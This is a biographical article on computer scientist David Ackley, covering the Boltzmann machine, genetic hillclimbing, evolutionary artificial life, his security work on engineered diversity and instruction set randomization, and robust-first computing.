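# David Ackley: a career in neural networks, artificial life and robust computing

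## Background and doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon, to 1987

David H. Ackley is an American computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of New Mexico. He is the first author of a 1985 paper on the Boltzmann machine, one of the neural networks that revived interest in machine learning during the 1980s. He later worked on artificial life and computer security, and since about 2009 he has designed computers that keep working when parts of them fail and that their owners can extend without limit. Ackley gives most of the dates of his career on his own web page:

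- Tufts University: a degree, before his graduate work
- Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh: doctorate, 1987
- Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), the research company of the regional US telephone companies: after the doctorate
- University of New Mexico, Albuquerque: from 1994
- Emeritus professor: since August 2018

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple, linked units. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and the network learns when a procedure adjusts the weights. Researchers in the 1980s often called such systems "connectionist".

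Hillclimbing searches for a good solution by repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that help. The name comes from picturing each possible solution as a point on a landscape, with its quality as the height of the ground. Juels and Wattenberg (1994), in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, describe a simple random version that starts anywhere, picks a neighbouring point at random, moves there if it is at least as high, and repeats. The weakness of hillclimbing is that a search that never moves downhill gets stuck on the first peak it reaches, however low that peak is.

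A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, and recombines and mutates the better ones. If the candidates are strings of bits, recombination can be as simple as cutting two strings at the same place and swapping their tails. Artificial life, which Ackley took up after his doctorate, is the study of lifelike processes, such as evolution and self-repair, in software, machines or chemistry.

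### Backgammon, and an e-mail to Hinton

At Carnegie Mellon, Ackley worked with Hans Berliner, whose backgammon program BKG had beaten the world champion in a match to seven points on July 15, 1979. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) called this the first time something man-made had defeated a world champion in a recognized intellectual activity. *The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes BKG's descendant QBKG, which could choose moves and also produce critical analyses of the possible moves in a wide variety of positions. QBKG judged positions on continuous scales instead of sorting them into fixed classes, and Berliner and Ackley compared these two ways of representing knowledge for competence, robustness and ease of explanation.

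One conclusion of the backgammon work appeared again three years later in a footnote to the Boltzmann machine paper. The conclusion was that even in a game, a program should use hard rules only to decide which moves are legal, not to judge which moves are good.

By then Ackley had changed advisers. In his first year of graduate study he tried to program a model from Geoffrey Hinton's chapter in the book *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*. He could not get it to work, so he e-mailed Hinton, whom he did not know, for help. Hinton joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty a year later and Ackley became his student, according to the University of New Mexico's *'24 Nobel Prize in Physics cited graduate work by UNM professor emeritus* (2024). According to a Honda Foundation biography, Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon from 1982 to 1987, so the e-mail dates from about 1981.

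Ackley was one of Hinton's first two doctoral graduates. The university also calls him Hinton's first doctoral student, but that is doubtful. The University of Toronto's list, *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*, has two names for 1987, Peter Brown and then Ackley, and Brown has told Goldman Sachs that he was Hinton's first graduate student. "First" could mean the first to start or the first to finish, and the list gives years but no months.

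### How a Boltzmann machine works

Hinton gave Ackley the job of writing a working program for the Boltzmann machine, a neural network of on/off units that switch at random according to an energy function and learn by matching the statistics of data. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) presented it as a way to solve problems with many "weak" constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. Interpreting a photograph is one such problem, since even the best interpretation usually breaks some constraint.

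Each unit stands for a small hypothesis about the problem, and "on" means that the network currently accepts it. A positive weight between two units means that the hypotheses support each other, and a negative weight means that they should not both hold. The links have the same strength in both directions. The energy of the whole network then measures how badly the current set of hypotheses fits together:

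E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ θᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. The first sum counts each pair of units once, and θᵢ is a threshold that makes unit i more or less likely to turn on. Low energy means a good fit. The physicist John Hopfield had used this kind of energy function for a network in 1982.

Because the links are symmetric, a unit can work out from its own neighbours how much the total energy would drop if it were on instead of off. This is its energy gap:

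ΔEₖ = Σ wₖᵢ sᵢ − θₖ

For a unit with threshold 1 and a single neighbour, connected by a weight of 3, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2 when the neighbour is on and −1 when it is off.

In Hopfield's network a unit turns on whenever its gap is positive. The energy then falls until no single switch can lower it further, which is hillclimbing turned upside down, and the network can get stuck in a poor valley in the same way. Hopfield had no reason to mind, since he used the valleys to store memories and wanted the network to fall into the nearest one. A search for the best interpretation has to be able to get out again. Ackley and colleagues therefore made the switching random. A unit turns on with probability

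p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T))

where T is a number that plays the part of temperature. With a gap of 2 and T = 1, the unit turns on with probability 0.88. At T = 10 the same gap gives only 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. A hot network mostly ignores energy differences and wanders; a cold one nearly always goes downhill.

This rule comes from statistical physics, and the physics supplies a useful result. If the network runs long enough at a fixed temperature it reaches thermal equilibrium, at which the relative probability of any two overall states depends only on their energies:

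P(a) / P(b) = exp(−(E(a) − E(b))/T)

Once the network reaches equilibrium, its starting state does not matter. Equilibrium takes a long time to reach at low temperatures, so the usual practice is to start at a high temperature and cool gradually, which is called simulated annealing. The network first finds a good broad region, then a good solution within it. According to the 1985 paper, this fails when the best solution is a deep, narrow and isolated energy minimum.

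The description so far assumes that the weights have already been chosen. The new part was a way to learn them. During training, the data set the states of the visible units, while learning determines what the hidden units represent. Hidden units are needed because links between pairs of visible units cannot express every regularity. For instance, pairwise weights among three visible units cannot enforce the rule that an even number of them must be on. But hidden units also make it hard to tell which of the network's many weights is responsible for an error, a problem that had stopped earlier researchers.

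The Boltzmann machine answers this by comparing two phases.

1. In the clamped phase, the program fixes the visible units to an example from the data, lets the hidden units settle to equilibrium, and records how often each pair of units is on together. Averaged over the examples, this is pᵢⱼ.
2. In the free phase, the program releases all the units, lets the network settle again, and records the same quantity, p′ᵢⱼ.
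3. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference: Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ), where ε sets the size of the step.

Suppose two units are on together 50% of the time when the data fix the states of the visible units, but only 30% of the time when the network runs freely. The difference is 20 percentage points, so the weight between them increases, and they will be on together more often. Learning stops when the two percentages match for every pair of units.

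It is not obvious that such a local rule should improve the network as a whole. The proof uses a measure of the mismatch between the data and the network's free behaviour:

G = Σ P(V) ln[P(V)/P′(V)]

The sum runs over all patterns V of the visible units, P(V) is a pattern's probability in the data, and P′(V) is its probability when the network runs freely. G is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because energy is a simple sum over weights and determines probability at equilibrium, the slope of G with respect to one weight is −(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)/T. The rule therefore moves every weight in the direction that reduces G, although each change uses only information about the two units the link connects. With hidden units, however, G can itself have local minima, and learning can settle in one that is not the lowest.

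### The encoder experiments

Ackley and colleagues tested the algorithm on the encoder problem, a small model of two parts of a network that must communicate through a narrow channel. The 4-2-4 version has two groups of four visible units, connected only through two hidden units. Each training pattern has one unit on in the first group and its counterpart on in the second. Two hidden units have exactly four on/off combinations, so the network must use a different combination for each of the four patterns. All weights start at zero, so the two groups have no code in common at first and must learn one.

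The simulations raised or lowered each weight by a fixed step of 2, according to the sign of the difference between the phases. They departed from the textbook rule in this way because no single value of ε suited both the gentle and the steep parts of G. The program also flipped a few bits of the training patterns at random. Without that noise, patterns that never occur in the data would need infinitely high energy, and so infinitely large weights.

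| Network | Runs | Outcome | Median learning cycles | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | 250 | All found four distinct codes | 110 | 1,810 |
| 4-3-4 | 200 | All found four codes at least two bits apart | 270 | 1,090 |
| 8-3-8 | 20 | 16 found all eight codes, 4 found seven | 1,570 for eight codes, 210 for seven | Stopped at 4,000 |
| 40-10-40 | One learning curve | 98.6% correct in the end | – | – |

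The 4-2-4 networks usually learned in the same stages. Their eight visible units have 256 possible patterns. Negative weights soon developed within each group, so only one unit per group tended to be on, which left 16 likely patterns. The networks needed the hidden units to narrow these to the correct four. Typically two patterns ended up sharing a code while another code went unused, and fixing this took the longest. Two units with the same code came on together too often in the free phase, so the learning rule kept lowering the weight between them, and their codes eventually moved apart.

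The perfect score on 4-2-4 took a lot of computation. Each learning cycle involved eight settlings with the data clamped and eight without, so the median run of 110 cycles needed 1,760 settlings to learn four patterns. By the same count, the median 8-3-8 run needed about 50,000 to find all eight codes. Learning tended to linger at solutions with seven codes because they were far more common and had almost as good a value of G.

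The 40-10-40 network had ten hidden units where six would have been enough in principle, and the spare capacity helped it learn codes that all differed in at least two bits. Ackley and his colleagues tested it by clamping each of the 40 units in the first group ten times and checking whether only the correct unit came on in the second. The network was right 98.6% of the time with very slow cooling, but faster cooling produced more errors. They concluded that the method suits problems that have many acceptable solutions and don't require the best one. They also called the algorithm, as it then stood, "very slow".

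### Who contributed what

Ackley's name comes first on the paper because the names are in alphabetical order, which Hinton proposed, according to the University of New Mexico. Ackley credits all the key ideas behind the machine to Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist then at Johns Hopkins University. He says that he programmed the simulator, gathered the data, wrote much of the text and suggested using the word "bias" for the negative of a threshold.

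The paper's references support this account. They include two 1983 papers by Hinton and Sejnowski alone, and a longer technical report on the machine from May 1984 that lists its authors non-alphabetically as Hinton, Sejnowski and Ackley. Still, the experiments contributed to the result, because nobody could tell from the mathematics how long learning would take or how often it would stall. Ackley remembers sitting in Hinton's office soon after the code first ran, reading out the remaining error after each round while Hinton plotted the falling numbers on a chalkboard.

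General Boltzmann machines never became practical because large networks take too long to reach equilibrium. A restricted version, with links only between visible and hidden units, learns much faster, and in the 2000s Hinton and others stacked such networks in layers to train deeper ones. Present-day language models do not use Boltzmann machines, but the machines were influential because they showed that a network with hidden units could learn its own internal codes. The Nobel committee cited this work when it gave Hinton a share of the 2024 physics prize. Sejnowski told UC San Diego that practical applications had to wait for vastly more computer power.

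### The thesis: genetic hillclimbing

When the Boltzmann machine paper came out, Ackley was already trying to combine neural networks with genetic algorithms. He presented *A Connectionist Algorithm for Genetic Search* (1985) at the first international conference on genetic algorithms, in Pittsburgh that July. His 1987 thesis, published as *A Connectionist Machine for Genetic Hillclimbing*, developed the combination in full.

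Its subject is "black box" optimization. The searcher can pick any point and learn its value, but at the outset knows nothing about the function except how many dimensions it has. Ackley illustrated one kind of landscape with a surface that slopes broadly towards a single best point but has small bumps all over it. This is the origin of the Ackley function, now a common test for optimization programs. In its standard form, which is due to Thomas Bäck and which programs try to minimize, it reads, for d variables:

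f(x) = −20 exp(−0.2 √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²)) − exp((1/d) Σ cos(2πxᵢ)) + 20 + e

The first term makes the broad bowl and the cosines make the bumps. At the origin the terms cancel and the value is 0, the lowest possible. At (1,1) it is about 3.63. Halfway between these points, at (0.5,0.5), it is about 4.25, so a search that moves straight from (1,1) to the origin has to go uphill first, and one that takes small steps and accepts only improvements will stay near (1,1). Ackley used the function only as an illustration. He did not test any search method on it in the thesis, and the method he developed there works on strings of bits, while this function's variables are ordinary numbers.

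That method is stochastic iterated genetic hillclimbing, or SIGH. In the *Introduction* to his thesis, Ackley (1987) describes it as a technique that came out of research on connectionist learning machines and mixes the behaviour of random hillclimbing with that of genetic search. An ordinary genetic algorithm stores what it has found in an explicit population of candidates, whereas SIGH stores it in the weights of a network, as connectionist machines do. The weights determine which bit strings the network is likely to try next, and SIGH adjusts them according to the value of each trial.

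This was meant to address a problem that simulated annealing and genetic algorithms share. Both start with a coarse search of the whole space and narrow down to one region. If that region is poor, they have already lost most of the information about the rest of the space. A genetic population, for example, ends up full of near-copies. According to the book's description, reproduced by the bookseller Ex Libris, the SIGH network can spread its search out again after it has converged and recover the coarse information that convergence had suppressed. It usually needed several rounds of narrowing and spreading to succeed on a complicated function.

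Ackley compared SIGH with several kinds of random hillclimbing on test functions he had devised and on graph partitioning problems, in which the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups while cutting as few links as possible. Ackley (1987), in *Empirical demonstrations*, pointed out that a method may do well on a problem that looks hard simply because its built-in assumptions happen to suit that problem. One fast success is therefore weak evidence that the method learns as it searches. The same caution applies to test functions that a method's inventor designed, although using several with different structures makes a lucky fit less likely.

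Hillclimbing performed better against genetic algorithms than many of their users assumed. Juels and Wattenberg cite the thesis as an early comparison of this kind, but in 1994 they still found informed comparisons "surprisingly rare". They ran simple random hillclimbing on four problems that other researchers had used to show the strength of genetic algorithms, and it matched or beat the published results on all four. One problem was to split a 100-point graph so that the links cut had the greatest total weight. With 50,000 evaluations per run, hillclimbing found the best possible split in 60 runs out of 100, and the genetic algorithm in 6.

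## Artificial life at Bellcore and computer security at New Mexico, 1987 to 2008

After his doctorate Ackley joined the Cognitive Science Research Group at Bellcore. Bellcore was shared by the seven regional telephone companies, the "Baby Bells", created in the 1984 breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T. The writer Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Ackley, explains why telephone companies funded work on simulated creatures in *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of *Out of Control*. A telephone network is in effect one very large computer with its work spread over many machines. Bellcore wanted better ways of computing on such systems, and it accepted that evolution is a kind of computation.

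Ackley came to artificial life by asking how little information a learner needs from its teacher. The Boltzmann machine had learned from complete examples. A weaker teacher might know only whether an answer is right, or whether the learner is getting closer. Ackley told Kelly that he was looking for the least informative teacher possible, and thought he had found it in death. Natural selection removes the creatures that fail without showing what they did wrong, yet it has produced pigeons that find their way home.

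A creature cannot learn from its own death. Ackley worked on this problem with Michael Littman, a colleague in the same group with whom he later made a podcast. Their answer was evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), in which evolution supplies inborn goals and each agent learns from them during its life.

### How ERL works

Each simulated creature, or agent, has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent currently senses and produces a single number for how good the situation is. The agent inherits this network's weights and keeps them unchanged for life. The action network takes in the same information and chooses the next move. Its starting weights are also inherited, but they change with experience. At each time step:

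1. The evaluation network scores the current situation.
2. The program subtracts the previous score: r = E(now) − E(before).
3. If r is positive, the program makes the agent's last action more likely in the situation where it took it. If r is negative, it makes that action less likely.
4. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

When an agent steps towards a plant and its score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, r is 0.3, so the agent becomes more likely to step towards plants.

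Step 3 needed a new technique because backpropagation, the usual way to train such networks, requires a correct target output, and r shows only whether things got better or worse. In Ackley and Littman's version, the action network outputs probabilities, from which the program draws two random bits that select one of four directions. The program then trains the network towards those bits after an improvement and towards the opposite bits after a setback.

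Ackley calls the evaluation network's scores feelings and thinks of them as teachers that living agents inherit through evolution. On this view, an agent's death counts against both its inborn feelings and what it learned from them.

The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. In *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain that an agent died if its energy ran too low or a predator killed it, and could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. It either copied its genes with some mutations or combined them with those of a nearby agent. The genes held the evaluation weights and the starting action weights, so offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. Unlike most genetic algorithms, this one did not use a formula to score each candidate. A set of genes succeeded if its carriers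 lived long enough to reproduce.

Ackley presented the work in February 1990 at the second artificial life conference, in Santa Fe, with a comic video in which the agents had smiley faces. Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, called the talk a high point of the meeting. According to figures he quoted from the abstract, successful agents could live for at least 25,000 steps, and lasting populations could pass through at least 300 generations before the simulation stopped at one million steps.

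### Evolution, learning, or both

Ackley and Littman published the full account in 1991 as *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. They compared populations by roughly the average time they survived over many runs. Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest, and those that only learned survived almost as long. Those that only evolved died out far sooner. Ackley and Littman also ran two controls, one with fixed random weights and one whose agents moved at random.

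The gap between the top two was narrow enough to need statistical testing, but the 1991 paper reported no confidence intervals or significance tests. It also left out the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, choosing their own values where the original gave none. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run.

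| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Runs still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 748 | 92 |

The three main groups ranked in the same order as in 1991. With this many runs, even the 60-step lead of evolution and learning combined over learning alone is larger than chance would explain, and so is the gap by which evolution alone trailed random movement.

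But 2,000 steps is a very short test of evolution. Ackley and Littman's figure of 300 generations in a million steps is about one generation every 3,300 steps. The new agents may breed faster, but the rebuilt experiment mostly measures how well populations survive early on. It can't show how much evolution adds over the long run, which was the claim Ackley and Littman cared about.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of weighted if-then rules. Populations whose rule lists both evolved and learned survived 1,277 steps on average, about 200 more than populations whose networks did both. Rule lists that only learned averaged 1,149 steps, still more than networks that evolved and learned, so in this world the type of controller mattered more than adding evolution to learning.

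### How inborn goals drift

In the early generations of Ackley and Littman's long runs, nearly all agents carried similar genes for scoring food as good, while the genes for their starting behaviour varied. An agent born without the habit of approaching food had to learn it, and could do so only if its evaluation network rewarded being near food. In later generations, agents were born with the habit and the genes for it hardly varied, but the genes for scoring food had begun to differ from one agent to the next.

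Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which something each generation had to learn becomes inborn over time. Learning keeps creatures alive long enough for mutation to produce an inborn version. Hinton, Ackley's former adviser, had shown the effect in 1987 with Steven Nowlan, in a much simpler model. Their networks had 20 connections and only one correct setting out of about a million. A network inherited each connection as on, off or "learnable", and could try 1,000 random settings of the learnable ones. If ten connections are correct at birth and ten are learnable, there are 1,024 combinations left to try, and 1,000 guesses will find the right one about 62% of the time. Learning therefore gave partly correct networks an advantage, and evolution found fully correct ones only when the networks could learn. The evidence for ERL was less complete. Mitchell and Forrest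 cautioned in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the effect there or measured its strength.

Once a behaviour is inborn, the goal that agents once learned it from matters less and can drift, because selection acts on what agents do. Suppose two agents are born with a strong habit of stepping towards plants, but a mutation makes one agent's evaluation network score plants as slightly bad. Both eat and breed. The mutant will slowly unlearn its habit, but if it breeds before that does much harm, its offspring inherit the habit intact, along with the faulty goal.

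Ackley used the word "perversities" for some of the odder goals and behaviours that appeared, including cannibalism and prey that "loved" predators. Attraction to predators would presumably be fatal to an agent that had to learn from scratch how to treat them, but it could persist where inborn behaviour already kept agents safe. Cannibalism may have arisen simply because corpses are food. In the 2026 version, a corpse provides half as much energy as a plant, so eating another agent can benefit the eater even if it harms the population.

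Ackley also tried to improve on evolution by hand. He noticed resources that his best-adapted agents were not using, edited their genes to make use of them, and put the agents back into the world. As individuals they did better than any agents before them, but their populations were always smaller. Ackley doubted that these populations would last more than 300 generations. They never died out in the runs Kelly describes, so he overstates the result when he calls it the first testable proof that what is best for an individual is not always best for its species. It is still a good example of how improving the obvious measure can make something else worse.

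### Lamarckian evolution and altruism

In ERL, as in nature, parents do not pass on what they have learned. Ackley and Littman next tried a system in which parents do, an idea named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In animals, this would require a way to work out which genetic changes would produce, say, a blacksmith's stronger arms. A program can skip that step if its "body" is just a copy of its genes.

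They used a parallel computer with 16,000 processors and 64 individuals on each, about a million in all. Each individual's body began as a copy of its genes, and the individual improved that copy during its life. Individuals passed on their original genes in the Darwinian run and the improved copy in the Lamarckian run. On the complicated problems they tried, the Lamarckian run found solutions almost twice as good, according to *Out of Control*. The result, published as *A Case for Lamarckian Evolution* (1994), applies to search problems where a solution and its description have the same form, and is not evidence that biological evolution could work this way.

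*Altruism in the Evolution of Communication* (1994) addressed another evolutionary puzzle. A warning call helps those who hear it, but it may take up the caller's time or draw a predator's attention, so natural selection would seem to favour animals that listen and keep quiet. Kinship is one well-known explanation for why animals call anyway. If most of the hearers are relatives, they probably carry many of the caller's genes, including any that make it call.

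### ccr, a network of private worlds

In 1989, while he was working on ERL, Ackley began ccr, a peer-to-peer system of linked worlds. He continued the project after moving to the computer science department at the University of New Mexico in 1994, and it ran until 2002. He described it in *ccr: A Network of Worlds for Research* (1997).

Each ccr user ran a world on their own computer. In that world, the user was what Ackley called an omnipotent "god" and could even program the laws of physics in a language designed for ordinary users. In someone else's world, the user was a "mere mortal" who had to follow the owner's rules. Ackley contrasts this arrangement with Facebook, where users reach one another only through the company's servers and the company holds their information.

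This arrangement makes security difficult. A visitor may bring along objects that contain program code, so the host's computer has to run code written by a stranger. It also has to know who the stranger is and cope if they send too much traffic. Ackley's system had a separate mechanism for each of these problems:

- **Identity and privacy:** public-key cryptography let users prove who they were and kept their messages private.
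- **Flooding:** the software adjusted how much network and processor time it gave to each connection, so one visitor could not use up all of it.
- **Foreign code:** a system of types restricted what code from another world could do. Ackley claims "credible safety" for this, which is more modest than a guarantee.

The system had a key server, so it was not completely decentralized. Ackley says that ccr was pivotal for his later work on security and computer architecture, but that many of its lessons never reached the research literature. This makes it hard to judge how well the protections worked against determined attackers.

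The experience also changed what Ackley counted as artificial life. Most researchers in the field used computers to imitate living things. In *Real artificial life* (2000), which takes examples from ccr, he discussed the growing feeling that computers, or the software on them, are themselves some kind of living system. If they are, biology might help engineers design them.

### Engineered diversity

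At New Mexico, Ackley became a colleague of Stephanie Forrest, who was already applying biology to computer security. She had also spoken at the 1990 Santa Fe conference, on using genetic algorithms to study arms spending between countries, and her 1993 review with Melanie Mitchell had included ERL. During a discussion of computer viruses at the 1990 conference, Danny Hillis of the computer company Thinking Machines suggested giving every machine a different operating system, and evolving the systems to make this practical. Larry Yaeger, who reported the suggestion, thought Hillis was mostly joking.

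Seven years later, in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) made a serious proposal along similar lines. They proposed engineered diversity, which means making copies of a program differ on purpose so that one attack does not work on all of them. Diversity helps living populations survive, because a disease that kills some individuals will usually spare others. Millions of computers, by contrast, run identical copies of the same program, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. The diversified copies would still do the same job and would differ only in details that users never notice.

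Engineers had already had several teams write the same software component independently, in the hope that the versions would not all fail at once. Earlier researchers had also used diverse components to detect viruses. Random changes cost much less than paying several teams, because a program can make them automatically.

In a small demonstration in the 1997 paper, Forrest and colleagues disrupted a simple buffer overflow attack by varying the amount of unused space in memory from one copy of a program to the next. A buffer is a fixed space in memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. If the program does not check the length of the data, any excess spills into the memory beyond, which holds the address the program will return to when it finishes its current task. An attacker can redirect the program by overwriting that address, but has to know how far it is from the start of the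 buffer. If the distance is 72 bytes in every copy, one carefully built message works everywhere. Adding a random amount of unused space to each copy makes the message overwrite the wrong place.

They expected such changes to have little effect on efficiency. Looking back, Ackley says that all their proposals reduced speed or increased memory use at least a little, and that this made it hard to convince compiler and operating system designers, who put efficiency first. He later developed this complaint into a general principle, robust-first computing.

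### Instruction set randomization

The most radical of these proposals changed the machine language. In a code injection attack, the attacker sends a program data that is really machine instructions, then uses a flaw such as a buffer overflow to make the processor run them. In *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks*, Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003) assumed that some hostile code would get in and tried to make sure that it would not work, whereas most defences try to close every route by which it could enter. A team at Columbia University independently reported similar work at the same conference.

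Their system, RISE, gives each running program its own secret instruction set. When a program starts, RISE scrambles its code by flipping each bit where a random key has a 1. Just before the processor runs an instruction, RISE flips the same bits again, which restores the original. Injected code arrives after the scrambling, so the second flip garbles it.

| | Program's own code | Injected code |
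|---|---|---|
| Original byte | 10010000 | 10010000 |
| Key | 01101100 | 01101100 |
| Byte in memory | 11111100 | 10010000 |
| Byte that the processor runs | 10010000 | 11111100 |

In this example, 11111100 is a valid instruction on Intel-type processors, although not the one the attacker wanted. Garbled code can therefore run past its first byte as a series of more or less random instructions, which will usually crash the program before long. The attacker does not gain control but may still shut down a service.

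RISE was a proof of concept. Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues built it on Valgrind, an open-source tool that translates a program's instructions while it runs (*Randomized Instruction Set Emulation*, 2005). This let them try the idea on ordinary processors, but translation in software makes programs run much more slowly. A processor with the unscrambling step built in could avoid most of that slowdown.

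Barrantes herself later studied how to break RISE. In *Known/Chosen Key Attacks against Software Instruction Set Randomization*, Barrantes and Weiss (2006) found that it was effective against attackers who did not know it was there. It could not stop attacks that change only a program's data, such as a stored value recording whether a user is an administrator, because these inject no code. Other attacks combined data and code to target the data that RISE itself relies on. Some kinds of brute-force guessing also worked.

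Instruction set randomization has not become a standard feature of ordinary computers. Processors and operating systems adopted a defence against injected code with less overhead: they mark the memory that holds data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of the program's own code. Scrambling would not stop that either, because RISE unscrambles the program's own code correctly.

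The broader idea of engineered diversity did become standard, through the work of many people besides Ackley and Forrest. Operating systems now routinely load the parts of a program at random places in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where they are. They also randomize the identifying numbers of running programs and the sequence numbers in internet connections, which makes it harder to forge a message in someone else's connection.

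Ackley's interest in biological defences also extended to medicine, and in the late 1990s he worked on computer models of influenza vaccination. The University of York's bibliography *David H. Ackley* lists a 1999 paper on how an earlier infection changes the protection a vaccine gives.

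## Robust-first computing and the T2 Tile Project, 2009 to 2026

Ackley's security work at New Mexico made some attacks harder, but people kept finding new flaws and vendors kept patching them. According to the University of New Mexico, years of patches and temporary fixes discouraged him so much that he took his research in a completely new direction. He had come to blame the decades computer scientists had spent optimizing efficiency because, as he puts it, "efficiency costs robustness". He had already encountered this trade-off on a small scale in his work on engineered diversity.

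His alternative was robust-first computing, the principle that surviving faults comes before correctness and efficiency in design. In *Robustness in Depth*, a talk for which he set up a grid of dozens of processors on a table, Ackley (2009) argued that hardware and software needed new roles. Traditionally, hardware must never make a mistake, and software is designed to be correct and fast on the assumption that it never does. That made sense when computers were rare, expensive and watched by staff. By 2009 processors had almost stopped getting faster, but chips were still getting cheaper, so designers could use some of a machine's chips for robustness.

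Hardware is reliable only because it is wasteful. An analog computer of the 1940s could aim a gun with fewer than ten amplifiers, whereas a digital one used thousands, mostly to keep small errors from growing. Ackley (2011), in *Robustness in computer science*, illustrated the principle with a calculation by the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose three copies of a component vote on an answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the result is more reliable than a single copy whenever

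ε + 3η² < η

With η at 5% and ε at 1%, the left side is 1.75%, so voting cuts the error rate by almost two thirds. Voting cannot bring the rate below 1%, however, because the vote counter can fail too.

### Sorting cards with a faulty comparison

Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, gave the name "CEO software" to programs designed for "Correctness and Efficiency Only", and used card sorting to show what they risk. He compared three well-known methods:

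- **Quick sort** picks one card, divides the rest into lower and higher cards, and repeats this on each part.
- **Merge sort** sorts two halves separately, then merges them by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards.
- **Bubble sort** goes through the whole list again and again, swapping neighbours that are out of order.

Programmers look down on bubble sort because it is slow. Ackley ran three sorting methods, including bubble sort, on 1,000 shuffled decks of 52 cards, with a comparison routine that gave a random answer 10% of the time. He measured the error by adding up how far each card ended from its proper place. A perfect deck scores 0, a reversed one 1,352 and a shuffled one about 900 on average. Bubble sort had by far the smallest average error, and none of the three averaged more than about 300.

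A list of four cards, 2 1 4 3, shows why. Suppose each algorithm gets its third comparison wrong. Bubble sort has already swapped 2 and 1 and left 2 and 4 alone, so its third comparison is between 4 and 3. It leaves them in the wrong order, but compares them again on the next pass and swaps them. Merge sort has already sorted the halves into 1 2 and 3 4, so its third comparison is between 1 and 3, to decide which goes first. It puts 3 first and never compares those two cards again. It ends with 3 1 2 4, an error of 4 out of a possible 8. Bubble sort cannot repair a mistake in its last pass, but a wrong swap there exchanges only two neighbours.

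Ackley also tried repeating each comparison six times and using the most common answer, which made quick sort and merge sort competitive with bubble sort. They would probably still do less work. Merge sort needs roughly 230 comparisons for 52 cards, or 1,380 if each is made six times, while a simple bubble sort can take 2,601. The first experiment therefore shows that extra comparisons improve robustness, but not that bubble sort is the best way to use them.

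Ackley's answer was that repetition works well only if the faults are independent, and real faults often come in bursts. He made the comparison routine "sticky", so that half the time it simply repeated its previous answer:

| Method | Average error with sticky faults |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Nearly 90 |
| Quick sort | Over 550 |
| Merge sort | Over 650 |
| Quick or merge sort, best of six | Over 250 |

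This is stronger evidence, since bubble sort had no protection designed for these faults and still did much better than methods that had some. Ackley repeated the argument in *The Path to Best Effort* (2018), a piece of fiction written as a research report from 2039, and reduced it to the question "Which algorithm will give the better wrong answer?"

By Ackley's own figures, bubble sort would take years to sort a billion items, which quick sort did on his laptop in under ten minutes. His argument applies to small jobs on computers that are idle most of the time and could use that time to check their work. The experiment also prompted an independent programmer to look for better robust sorting methods and publish the work on Hackage as *tensort*, a package for the programming language Haskell.

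### Designing for unlimited size

Larger machines have a greater need for robustness. Suppose a processor makes an average of one undetected error every million hours. A single processor will probably never make such an error during its working life, but a machine with 1,000 processors will average one every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Better hardware only increases the machine size at which these errors start to matter.

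In *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability*, Ackley and Cannon (2011) made this a requirement for computer design. A design is indefinitely scalable if the owner can keep adding hardware, without redesigning the machine, until money, space or electricity runs out. The paper won a prize for the "Most Outrageous Opinion" at the operating systems workshop where it appeared.

The requirement rules out several things that ordinary computers depend on:

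- **A global clock.** No signal travels faster than light, which covers only about 10 cm during one tick of a 3 GHz processor. A large machine cannot keep all its parts in step.
- **Fixed-width addresses.** An address with a set number of digits can name only so many places. Parts of the machine have to refer to each other by relative position, such as "two steps to the left".
- **Guaranteed determinism.** With enough hardware running for long enough, some undetected error will reach the software.
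- **A common starting moment.** The machine has to work while people are still building it, so it can't rely on every part starting up together.

By this standard even the internet, as people normally use it, is only finitely scalable. Its newer addressing system allows more than 10³⁸ addresses, and nobody is likely to need more, but Ackley (2016), in *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, makes no exception for numbers that are large enough in practice. He argues that a limited supply of unique names also brings other problems, such as central registries and forged identities. That is a reasonable argument for using the rule as a design constraint, although it doesn't show that anyone needs a machine without limits.

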